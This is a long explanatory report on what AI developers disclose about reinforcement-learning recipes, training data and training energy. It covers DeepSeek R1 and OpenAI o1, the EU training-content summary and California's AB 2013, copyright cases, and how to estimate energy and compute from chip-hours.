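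Task difficulty therefore matters. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p<sup>8</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>. This chance is about 99% when p is 50% but about 8% when p is 1%. A developer has to choose problems that suit its current model and replace them as the model improves, so a published difficulty schedule would soon be out of date. A large set of tasks with reliable verifiers would stay useful longer, and other developers could use it with their own models.

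The recipe also includes how much compute to use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has used the equivalent of a few percent of its pre-training compute, while OpenAI has used an undisclosed but rapidly growing amount.

DeepSeek describes V4's post-training as two stages. It first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use, each on examples to imitate and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO. It then trains one model to reproduce the skills of all the specialists. DeepSeek's overview names the update rule and the method for combining the specialists, but describes the training data only as high-quality and domain-specific, and the reward models only as tailored to each area's success criteria. At K3's launch, Moonshot similarly explained much of the architecture but not the training datasets or methods.

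This suggests that in 2026 even open developers guard tasks, verifiers and data more closely than update rules, though two companies are a small sample and Moonshot promised a fuller technical report. The pattern makes commercial sense because a rival can implement GRPO in an afternoon but might need months to build thousands of reliable programming environments.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. Its charts showed scores on a mathematics exam rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not publish the tasks, verifiers or update rule. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead, and it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

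DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of the finished model, R1, with a paper explaining the method. To make one version, DeepSeek took V3's pre-trained base and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without first showing it examples of reasoning. That version's score on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70% during training. DeepSeek later estimated that renting chips for R1's training cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

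Within days, a group at Berkeley reported reproducing part of the result for less than $30. Its model, TinyZero, had 3 billion parameters and learned to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle. The experiment covered one narrow task with an exact verifier, so the result confirmed the method, but the model was not a rival to R1.

Other small teams instead trained on the output of existing models. Ten days before the R1 paper, another Berkeley group released Sky-T1, trained for less than $450 on answers from an open reasoning model made by Alibaba. In early February a team led by Stanford researchers released s1, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, using 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. It beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. All three groups started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and their reported costs leave out the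 far more expensive pre-training.

### What the launch, the paper and the answers each gave away

DeepSeek's preview shows how much a capable rival could do before anyone published a full recipe for a model like o1. The ten weeks between OpenAI's launch and the preview were probably too short to develop a reasoning model from scratch, and DeepSeek had already described GRPO in a paper on mathematics in February 2024. The launch more likely gave DeepSeek a reason to spend more on work already under way. Rivals could also learn from the charts that further training would keep improving results, not just that the method worked.

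The R1 paper helped a wider group. A few students could now test the idea in days because they knew which base model, reward and update rule to try. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked for it, including one that rewarded individual steps of reasoning. Such reports can save rivals some of the search that Barnett's estimates leave out.

Sky-T1 and s1 did not require the R1 paper or OpenAI's method, because their developers could train on another model's written reasoning. Companies can make this harder by hiding their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did, but customers still see the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through a total of more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By comparison, s1 used about 1,000 examples. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the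 count does not show how much the rivals' models improved.

DeepSeek combines V4's specialists through on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Each answer therefore provides feedback on every token. A developer can do this with its own models or with public weights. A customer using a closed model through an API usually gets the text and at most a few probabilities, and so learns less from each answer.

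For o1, the launch may have been the most hazardous disclosure, at least to leading rivals. Every well-funded laboratory learned from it that a large investment in this kind of reinforcement learning would succeed, and OpenAI could not have sold the product without revealing that reasoning before answering worked. This is one case, and it does not show how soon DeepSeek would have reached the same result if OpenAI had kept o1 private. The argument also fails for techniques such as Muon, since a company can use a better optimiser to improve a product without revealing the method to customers.

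A reviewer should judge the hazard of a technical report by what it reveals beyond what rivals can learn from the launch. Once o1 was on sale, a leading laboratory would have learned very little from a statement that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A library of tasks and verifiers would have saved that laboratory months of work, and would have helped small teams with public weights even more. The decision to launch should be assessed separately and first, because withholding the method afterwards may delay the strongest rivals by only a few months.

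## Training data as trade secret and as a matter of public account

DeepSeek and Moonshot explained their architectures in detail but said little about their training data, and most makers of closed models publish even less. These companies keep their data secret partly because a well-prepared dataset can make one model better than another of the same size, and partly because a list of sources can help someone sue them for copyright infringement. Authors, privacy regulators and researchers want to know what the models learned from, but few of them need the facts that a competitor would want most.

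### The parts of a training dataset

"Training data" covers at least eight things that a developer could disclose separately. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Part | Who wants it | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Authors, publishers, researchers | Little from famous sources, more from obscure ones |
| Licences and consent | Rights holders, data workers, courts | Names of suppliers, but nothing about how to train |
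| Presence of personal data | The people concerned, privacy regulators | Very little |
| Presence of hazardous or test material | Auditors | Very little, if the answer is a yes or a percentage |
| Mixture shares | Researchers, auditors checking for bias | A lot, if there are many sources |
| Filters | Researchers, auditors | A lot |
| Synthetic data | Customers, makers of the models that wrote it | Little from the models' names, a lot from the prompts and selection rules |
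| The data itself | Researchers who want to repeat the training | Nearly everything |

A mixture share depends on how heavily the developer sampled a source as well as on the source's size. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-3's training covered about 44% of its Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, so each Wikipedia token had nearly eight times the weight of a Common Crawl token.

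A rival could look for a good data mixture by training small models on different ones. GPT-3's training data had five sources, and trying three weights for four of them takes 81 runs. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in each run would take 4.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total, or about $78,000 at the price DeepSeek gave for V3. Publishing the shares would save a rival little money on a mixture this simple. With twenty sources there would be more than a billion combinations, so the rival would have to rely on judgement and the published shares would save it more.

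Filters transfer better than shares, because a developer can apply a filter to any collection of web text. Filters are also worth more on larger runs. If a third of the text taught a model nothing and a filter could remove it, DeepSeek would have saved about $1.8 million on V3's pre-training. At the same price per operation, the saving would be about $270 million on a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

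These are examples, and the measured evidence is less direct. IBM spent twice as much on data processing for its Granite model as on the final pre-training run, so it evidently thought the work worthwhile. The 2025 experiment that filtered out text about biological threats did not test whether filtering can improve general performance. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, but could not separate the effect of good data from that of good engineering.

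### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, any company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary is public, unlike the documentation that regulators can request in confidence. The duty to publish it also applies to open-source models. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

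California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, requires a similar statement from developers of generative AI. The table compares the two statements, and its California column follows *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Part | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of large ones, a description of the rest | Sources and the purpose each one serves |
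| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | Sources, as above |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Copyright | How the developer respected opt-outs | Whether the data include protected material |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used customers' conversations or data from its other services | Whether the data include personal information |
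| Amount | One of three ranges for each type of content | A general range |
| Mixture shares | Not required | Not required |
| Filters | Measures to remove illegal content | Cleaning and processing, in summary |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | Whether and how the developer used it |

The Commission protected trade secrets by requiring different levels of detail for different types of source. Developers need only confirm that they have licensed data, because the rights holders who signed the contracts already know. They must name a private dataset from another supplier only if its use is public knowledge. The Commission states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. They must describe how they removed illegal content, but not how they selected data to make the model more capable, which is the filtering a competitor would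 most like to copy.

Some of the thresholds let developers withhold information that matters to the public. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type. Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens were less than 1% of GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl text, so OpenAI would not have had to name Wikipedia, even though it gave Wikipedia extra weight. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so GPT-3 falls in the same range as a model trained on 30 times as much text.

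Developers disclose less if they rely on someone else's crawl. A company that scrapes the web itself must list the largest domains, though small companies can stop at 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. A company that downloads the same pages from Common Crawl only has to name Common Crawl. Outsiders can look up which pages that archive holds, but they can't tell which ones the developer kept after filtering.

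### AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

Legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024 so that Californians could make informed choices about AI products. Shen and colleagues trace how the bill became vaguer as it passed through the legislature. After early objections about feasibility and trade secrets, committee amendments replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary". Lobbyists then argued that revealing training data could harm competition. The Senate version allowed ranges for the number of data points and exempted more uses, such as systems that operate aircraft. Senate floor amendments later limited the bill to generative AI.

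OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted statements when the law took effect in January 2026. In a short document, OpenAI mentions public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquired and processed data. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

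xAI sued in federal court to block the law. It argued that compulsory disclosure would take its trade secrets and force it to speak, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments, and that the law gives competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. The statements from OpenAI and Google weaken this argument, because a rival could learn almost nothing about training from either. It would be stronger if California insisted on a detailed list of sources with the purpose of each one. xAI also argued that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers, and Shen and colleagues make much the same criticism, although they want better disclosure instead of none.

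### How developers have complied in Europe

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the EU summaries they could find by January 2026. They broke the Commission's template into 242 checks and weighted each one by importance. One researcher scored every check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second reviewed the scores. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether readers can find and understand it.

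A first search for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI found none. Further searching found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that was not presented as the required summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% | 71% |
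| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, not how much the reader learns. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose and scored well by saying so. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and the second researcher's check was not independent of the first researcher.

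When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Its document scored below 10% on public datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data alike. A company protecting only its most valuable methods would have answered at least some of these questions, so Microsoft's document doesn't look like a careful defence of trade secrets.

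In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded laboratories can too. This is convincing about the workload but less relevant to the commercial and legal costs, which are lower for a project that publishes its data anyway. In January, when the Commission could not yet enforce the duty, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

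According to Mondaq, in August 2026 the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies that had no summary and had not joined its informal talks about compliance. The number therefore leaves out any company that had no summary but was taking part in the talks. The AI Office also asked the companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It can check that a developer filled in the summary template properly, but the Commission's notice says that the AI Office will not check whether a developer used any particular work.

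### Matching each goal to a disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures into two levels. The lower level is documentation, which describes either the dataset (its size, sources and processing) or its supply chain (who collected it, under what licence and for what pay). The higher level is access to the data. Membership access lets someone submit a document and learn whether the dataset contains it, subset access lets them see some of the data, and full access lets them see all of it. The researchers then match each goal of transparency to the least disclosure that would serve it.

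| Goal | Least disclosure that serves it |
|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | Documentation of the dataset |
| Find out whether a model's training data included one's own name | Membership access |
| Find out whether a model's training data included a copyrighted work | Membership access |
| Check that the developer had licences | Documentation of the supply chain |
| Check whether particular test questions were in the data | Membership access |
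| Check that the data represent a population | A large random sample, or full access |
| Check that data workers received fair pay | Documentation of the supply chain |

Lawmakers often state one goal and then require a disclosure that serves another, which Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. Under AB 2013, a photographer can learn that a model's training data include copyrighted works, but she needs to know whether they include hers. No current policy requires membership access, which would let her check. Documentation can also be the wrong tool. It does not show whether the finished model is biased, because a developer with unrepresentative data can give rare examples more weight during training.

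A disclosure law may require more than anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels, which advocates of transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the government later stopped random testing. Training data are harder to check than vitamins, because an outsider with access only to the finished model cannot confirm even the totals in a summary. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, and private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money.

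Even accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Consumers rarely read long documents, and they cannot choose a model with better data habits if every strong model learned from the same web pages. Companies can also adapt to a rule without improving. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, manufacturers reported it in more foods because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material is similarly uninformative, since it would be true of almost any model. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profit groups who can interpret them for the public.

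### A writer who asks about one book

A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her latest book could start with the developer's EU summary, but it may list a large collection of books without the titles in it. If her publisher licensed the book to the developer, the summary shows only that the developer licensed some text, so she would have to ask the publisher.

Asking a model to recite a book will not settle whether the book was in its training data, because a model can learn from a book without being able to recite it. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which models completed passages word for word although the passages were not in their training data, which makes a correct recitation weaker evidence that a text was included.

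The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped particular web domains for training, but developers can refuse. The recommendation also covers only domains where rights holders themselves made the work available, so it does not help if a developer took a novel from a pirate site.

Membership access would answer her question if the developer reports what share of the book it found, rather than only yes or no. A 90,000-word novel contains 1,800 passages of 50 words. If the training data include only reviews that quote ten of those passages, a search will find about 0.6% of the book. If the data include the whole novel, the search will find nearly all of it, even with some scanning errors. A search for identical words would still miss a translation.

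The novelist also needs to know where the copy came from. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, contrasts this with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which another court rejected fair use for a commercial system. Anthropic later settled its case for $1.5 billion, according to Wan and colleagues. The source also matters in the EU, where companies may copy works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. An answer such as "yes, from a purchased copy" would give the novelist most of what she needs without revealing a mixture share or a filter.

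If a developer tells an author that it did not train on her work, she cannot check this herself. An auditor with access to the data could, and a US court has let authors suing OpenAI inspect its training data. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset before training, so that others could later check whether it had altered the records. For now, she depends on the developer's goodwill or a lawsuit. Kochetkov analysed 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that gives developers a general duty to acknowledge to authors that they trained on their works.

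### Records of the models behind a model

A growing share of training data comes from other models, which write examples, grade answers and filter web pages. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record these links in a model map, a diagram of the datasets, models, websites and tests that fed into a model. Each connection has a label, such as "wrote training data for" or "filtered". The researchers mapped 15 model families by hand from published documents and recorded 2,778 connections of 13 types. Some chains of connections went back nine steps.

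Records of what a model was trained on can help its developer find the cause of a fault. An early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements because Anthropic had accidentally trained it on text in which Claude 3 had made them up. A customer who notices the same error in two companies' products could use the records to check whether both learned from the same source. The records also show who might have a claim against the developer, since some companies forbid customers to train competing models on their output.

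The maps are only as complete as the documents used to make them. OLMo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,357 connections in its map, nearly half as many as the researchers recorded across all 15 families. This is probably because its developer publishes more than its rivals do, not because it depends more on other models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes software that produces such records automatically during training. It also stresses that records need protection against tampering before anyone can rely on them for compliance.

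A competitor would learn from a map mainly which models a developer trusts as teachers and judges, but not the prompts, the selection rules or how much synthetic text the developer used. The EU template already requires the names of commercial models that wrote training data, but it excludes models that only cleaned or enriched the data. That exclusion matters because Hong and colleagues cite studies in which filtering models removed more text about some groups of people than others. Naming the filtering model would let researchers test it for this problem, although a rival could then use the same filter.

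### Where secrecy and accountability conflict

Rights holders need to know which sources a developer used, under what licences, and whether particular works were included. Competitors gain most from knowing each source's share of the data and how the developer filtered it. A developer can therefore usually give rights holders what they need without helping competitors. This is harder when sources are obscure, when the developer answers questions about many works at once, and when auditors need to check the data for bias.

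Rivals can use a full source list to find data they had overlooked. Most large developers already collect as much of the public web as they can, so they learn nothing from seeing a famous website on the list. But naming a specialist forum or a digitised archive that few others have noticed creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and a rival could collect the same material within weeks. Rivals could also learn which suppliers are worth approaching for an exclusive contract.

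The EU's rule limits what rivals can learn by requiring developers to list only the domains that supplied the most text, which are usually well known. But an individual writer's website is probably too small to be listed. A longer public list would help both writers and rivals. Having developers answer requests about particular domains is a better compromise, because a writer can find out whether her own site was used without the developer publishing the whole list.

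Rivals could exploit such answers by asking often enough. A company that owns a million web pages could ask which of them a developer had trained on, then train a classifier on the results to imitate the developer's filter. The developer could prevent this by disclosing only whether it had collected a page, before any filtering. That would also help the novelist, since copyright law covers copying and the developer copied her book even if a filter later removed it. She would no longer learn whether the model had trained on it, but the developer could disclose that to people who prove they own the work.

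Checking whether training data represent a population creates a conflict that is harder to resolve. Shen and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs a large random sample, but such a sample also reveals how much of the data comes from each source. From 10,000 random examples, someone who could recognise the sources could estimate a 60% share to within about one percentage point. Drawing the same number of examples from each source would hide the shares from the auditor as well as from competitors. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can have the random sample, but the public probably cannot have it without competitors getting it too.

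Some of the secrecy has more to do with copyright suits than with competitors. California can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, so the state would have to prove 600,000 violations to match the *Bartz* settlement. A developer that fears a copyright suit more than a fine has good reason to describe its sources vaguely, whether or not they are valuable secrets. A reviewer should therefore ask a company that withholds its source list which entries would help a rival build a model. The risk of a suit over a source falls on the company, not the public, and the ability to sue is one reason rights holders want the list.

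## Energy use and emissions of training

Grid operators, climate regulators and people who live near data centres want to know how much energy a training run used, though they have no interest in training methods. Developers rarely publish this number. An outsider who knows how many chip-hours a run took can estimate its energy use with three multiplications, and one who knows the energy use can reverse the calculation to estimate compute.

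### From chip-hours to energy

The usual formula is

E = chip-hours × p × S × B

E is the energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh) and p is the average power of one chip in kilowatts. S is the server overhead, which accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the chips. B is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which accounts for the building overhead, mainly cooling and losses in the power supply. At a PUE of 1.2, the building draws 1.2 kWh for every kWh that reaches the computers.

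DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million hours on chips with a maximum rated power of 0.7 kW. If S is 1.5 and B is 1.2, the energy is

2.79 million × 0.7 × 1.5 × 1.2 ≈ 3.5 million kWh,

or 3.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

Most of the uncertainty is in the last three numbers. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that the H100s that trained the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models each drew about 0.6 kW during heavy work. They used Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 for server overhead and a PUE of 1.2 from the company hosting the cluster. These values again give 3.5 GWh for DeepSeek-V3, because the lower chip power and higher server overhead cancel out. *Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* (2025) gives an average American PUE of 1.56 for 2024, which would raise the first estimate to 4.6 GWh.

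Leaving out S, as many estimates do, would lower the DeepSeek-V3 figure to 2.3 GWh. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) measures only the chips' power, so it presents its results as a lower bound. It also notes that Meta's reports on the first three generations of Llama assumed the chips drew their full rated power throughout, which would overstate p.

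The formula works well when a developer publishes the inputs. *Made in Hungary* (2026) used it to estimate the emissions from training RACKA, a small Hungarian model, to within 3.5% of its developer's figure. It could not do the same for a model from the Hungarian bank OTP, because the bank's report gave the number of chips and the training time but not the power draw of its unusual chips. Chip-hours are more often missing. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found or derived them for only 26% of the models in Epoch AI's database.

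### From energy to emissions

A training run's emissions are its energy use multiplied by the carbon intensity of its electricity, in kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh. The utility that powers the Olmo 3 cluster in Texas reports 0.332 kg per kWh, so a 3.5 GWh run there would emit about 1,170 tonnes. Flying about 700 people from Beijing to New York would emit about the same amount, at the 148 grams per passenger-kilometre that *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) assumes for long flights.

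Carbon intensity can be location-based or market-based. A location-based figure is the average for the grid where the data centre is. A market-based figure reflects the electricity the company has contracted for, including any certificates it buys from wind or solar farms. If a developer in Texas bought certificates for all 3.5 GWh, it could report market-based emissions of close to zero, although the grid's power stations would run as before. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) uses 0.004 kg per kWh for a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower. This is closer to a market-based figure because it describes the computer's own supply rather than the Finnish grid average. At that intensity, DeepSeek-V3's training would have emitted 14 tonnes.

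The choice of accounting method probably explains why AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that its model had used 570,000 to 760,000 kWh but emitted anywhere from 2 to 300 tonnes, a 150-fold range. Dividing the emissions by the energy gives intensities from about 0.004 to 0.39 kg per kWh, roughly the gap between pure hydropower and the average American grid. The uncertainty therefore seems to come from the accounting rather than the training run. Readers can infer very little about energy use from an emissions total without a stated method, and Meta's method changed from one Llama report to the next.

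Location matters just as much for inference, the running of the finished model for its users. In *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), the Swedish company Berget AI calculated that a typical request to Kimi K3 emits about 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas on identical hardware. The company sells access to models and benefits commercially from this comparison, but the result follows from the difference between the two electricity grids.

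Training and inference need separate figures because inference now uses most of the computing. The energy trade publisher Enlit reports that the European Environment Agency, citing MIT research, puts inference at about 80% to 90% of AI computing. Training energy is a single total, while inference energy grows with every request, so a combined figure depends on when the developer stopped counting.

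### From energy back to compute

A rival or forecaster who knows the energy used and the type of chip can estimate chip-hours by dividing the energy by p × S × B. With the values in the worked example, each chip-hour uses 1.26 kWh. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used an estimated 1,423 megawatt-hours (MWh), which would imply 1.13 million chip-hours. The actual number was about 1.05 million, so the estimate is about 8% too high. This test is easier than a real case would be because Morrison and colleagues calculated the building's energy from chip power instead of metering it.

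To convert chip-hours to compute, an outsider has to guess the utilisation. At 20% to 60%, 3.5 GWh on H800 chips implies 2.0 to 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The range widens to 1.3 to 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> if the outsider also allows for a power draw of 0.6 to 0.7 kW per chip, a server overhead of 1.5 to 1.74 and a PUE of 1.04 to 1.56. Both ends of that range are within a factor of about 2.5 of DeepSeek-V3's actual total, 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

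AI21 Labs published both energy use and training compute for the same model, which allows a better test of estimating compute from energy. If the company used H100s, its energy figures imply 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and it reported 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

An energy figure is therefore about as revealing as a compute figure, with a somewhat larger error. The error grows in three situations:

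- The chip type is unknown. An H100 can do about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per kWh as the older A100, going by their rated power and peak speed.
- Reinforcement learning took much of the time. Chips doing the parameter updates for Olmo 3 sat idle for about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to write the practice attempts, and drew only 0.13 to 0.22 kW. Dividing the energy of one model's final post-training stages by 1.26 kWh would have given 37% too few chip-hours.
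- The developer rounds or pools the figure. If DeepSeek had reported only "between 1 and 10 GWh", the implied compute would range over a factor of 60. The whole Olmo 3 project used about 12.3 GWh, and an outsider who mistook that for the 32-billion-parameter model's pre-training run would overestimate its compute almost ninefold.

The reverse calculation can also expose a bad estimate. *The environmental impact of ICT* repeats an estimate that training GPT-4 used 7,200 MWh. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts the same run at 57 million hours on A100 chips. At the A100's rated 0.4 kW and the overheads above, that would take 41 GWh, nearly six times as much. On the same assumptions, 7,200 MWh would power A100s for 10 million hours, and even at peak speed they could perform only 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took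 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so either its estimate is far too high or the energy estimate is far too low. With 57 million hours, the implied utilisation is a plausible 33%. A regulator could compare a developer's own figures in the same way, and electricity meter readings are harder to alter than a count of operations.

### Energy disclosure under EU and California law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the known or estimated energy consumption of each model. Companies that only use someone else's model do not have this duty, as the law firm White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* explains. Under the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code, regulators can request the figure, but the public cannot see it.

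National authorities receive a model's training compute only as an order of magnitude, but its training energy use to two significant figures. If they also learn the chip type, they can use the energy figure to narrow the range for compute from tenfold to between threefold and sixfold. Whoever chose to round the compute figure may not have intended this, but the authorities have a duty to protect trade secrets.

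A developer may write "N/A" for energy if a cloud or hardware company withholds information critical to the estimate, though it should say what kind of information it lacks. The form also lets a developer without a measurement estimate energy from its computing resources, so the exemption should rarely apply. MLex's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, criticised the code for lacking enforceable energy requirements.

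The European Commission is still working out how to measure AI's energy use. It consulted developers in April and May 2026 for a study that may lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission thinks a full assessment needs data on compute, electricity and hardware. A public label listing all of these would give a rival most of what it needs to work out chip-hours and utilisation, but a label showing only an efficiency grade would not.

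California's emissions reporting rules apply to companies, not individual models. By 10 November 2026, any company that does business in the state and has annual revenue above $1 billion had to report its direct emissions and those from the energy it buys. The state will publish the reports in early February, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces human rights complaint over climate emissions*. Just before the deadline, a federal appeals court upheld this requirement but blocked more detailed reports, due in 2027, that would have covered suppliers, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026).

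The court's decision matters for AI because many developers rent their chips. When a cloud company buys the electricity, the emissions may appear in that company's report, combined with those of its other customers, and the developer's reported emissions could look small. Eric Masanet, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that company reports also don't list AI separately.

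### What developers have published

Stanford HAI lists ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index as disclosing nothing about energy, carbon or water, with IBM, Writer and Meta as the exceptions. IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model, so it disclosed energy, carbon and water for the final run. The ten include DeepSeek, even though its chip-hours are public and anyone can estimate the energy from them.

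In May 2026, the G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* listed reports from only two companies that develop leading models, Google and Mistral. The table adds AI21 Labs' 2024 figures and the Olmo 3 study.

| Developer | What the figures cover | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | One model's training | 570,000 to 760,000 kWh; 2 to 300 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent |
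| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, including 18 months of use | 20,400 tonnes; 281 million litres of water |
| Google | Answering prompts, with no training | Energy, emissions and direct water use for a median prompt |
| Allen Institute for AI | All of Olmo 3's development, including experiments and synthetic data | 12.3 GWh; 4,251 tonnes; 15.9 million litres |

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* calls its totals the footprint of training, but they include a year and a half of use. Mistral also reported that a 400-token reply emits 1.14 grams, so the total equals the emissions of about 18 billion replies. Readers cannot separate training from use without knowing how many replies the model gave in that time. Two consultancies reviewed the study, which makes the total more credible but does not solve this problem. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts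 are AI companies disclosing?* criticises Mistral for omitting total energy and Google for saying too little about what counts as a median query.

The Olmo 3 study is the only one in the table that separates emissions by stage. The final runs emitted 647 tonnes, 15% of the total, while experiments, failed runs and other development emitted 2,757 tonnes. Post-training the larger reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as post-training the version that answers directly, mostly because the reasoning model wrote practice attempts that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The Allen Institute is a non-profit that publishes its recipes, so it had little to lose by giving this breakdown. For a commercial developer, the breakdown would be more sensitive than the total because it shows how much effort went into each stage.

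### Who needs which figure

Grid planners need to know how much power a site will draw, when, and where, and they cannot work these out from training energy alone. DeepSeek-V3's 3.5 GWh could mean an average of 2.4 megawatts for two months or 15 megawatts for ten days, and the second would require more grid capacity. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 126 megawatts at 1.26 kW per chip, whichever model it trains.

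Residents near data centres also need figures for their local site. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI promised communities clear data on the energy and water use of its projects, lower consumption at peak times and no nondisclosure agreements in its data centre deals. It made the promise two days after American voters backed many candidates who favoured curbs on data centres. OpenAI says it will report publicly on its progress, but no regulator enforces the pledge.

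Climate regulators want yearly emissions by company or site, and outsiders can already estimate some of these. A Harvard-led team used satellite images, facility records and federal power-station data to estimate that 403 large American data centres consumed 82 terawatt-hours and emitted 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 in the year to April 2025 (Tom's Guide, *U.S. data centers emit as much CO2 as all of Denmark*). The team could not separate AI from other cloud computing, but a developer could publish its own split without mentioning any single model.

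Training one model uses a small part of such totals. DeepSeek-V3's 3.5 GWh is about 0.004% of the 82 terawatt-hours. At the same energy per operation, a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use about 530 GWh, or 0.6% of the total.

Researchers are the main group who need energy figures for each model. They want to know whether new methods use less energy, how much goes to reasoning and how much the experiments add, none of which a site total would show. A buyer comparing two models would learn more from the energy per request, measured on a stated task and hardware, because that energy use recurs with every request.

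### Reasons for withholding

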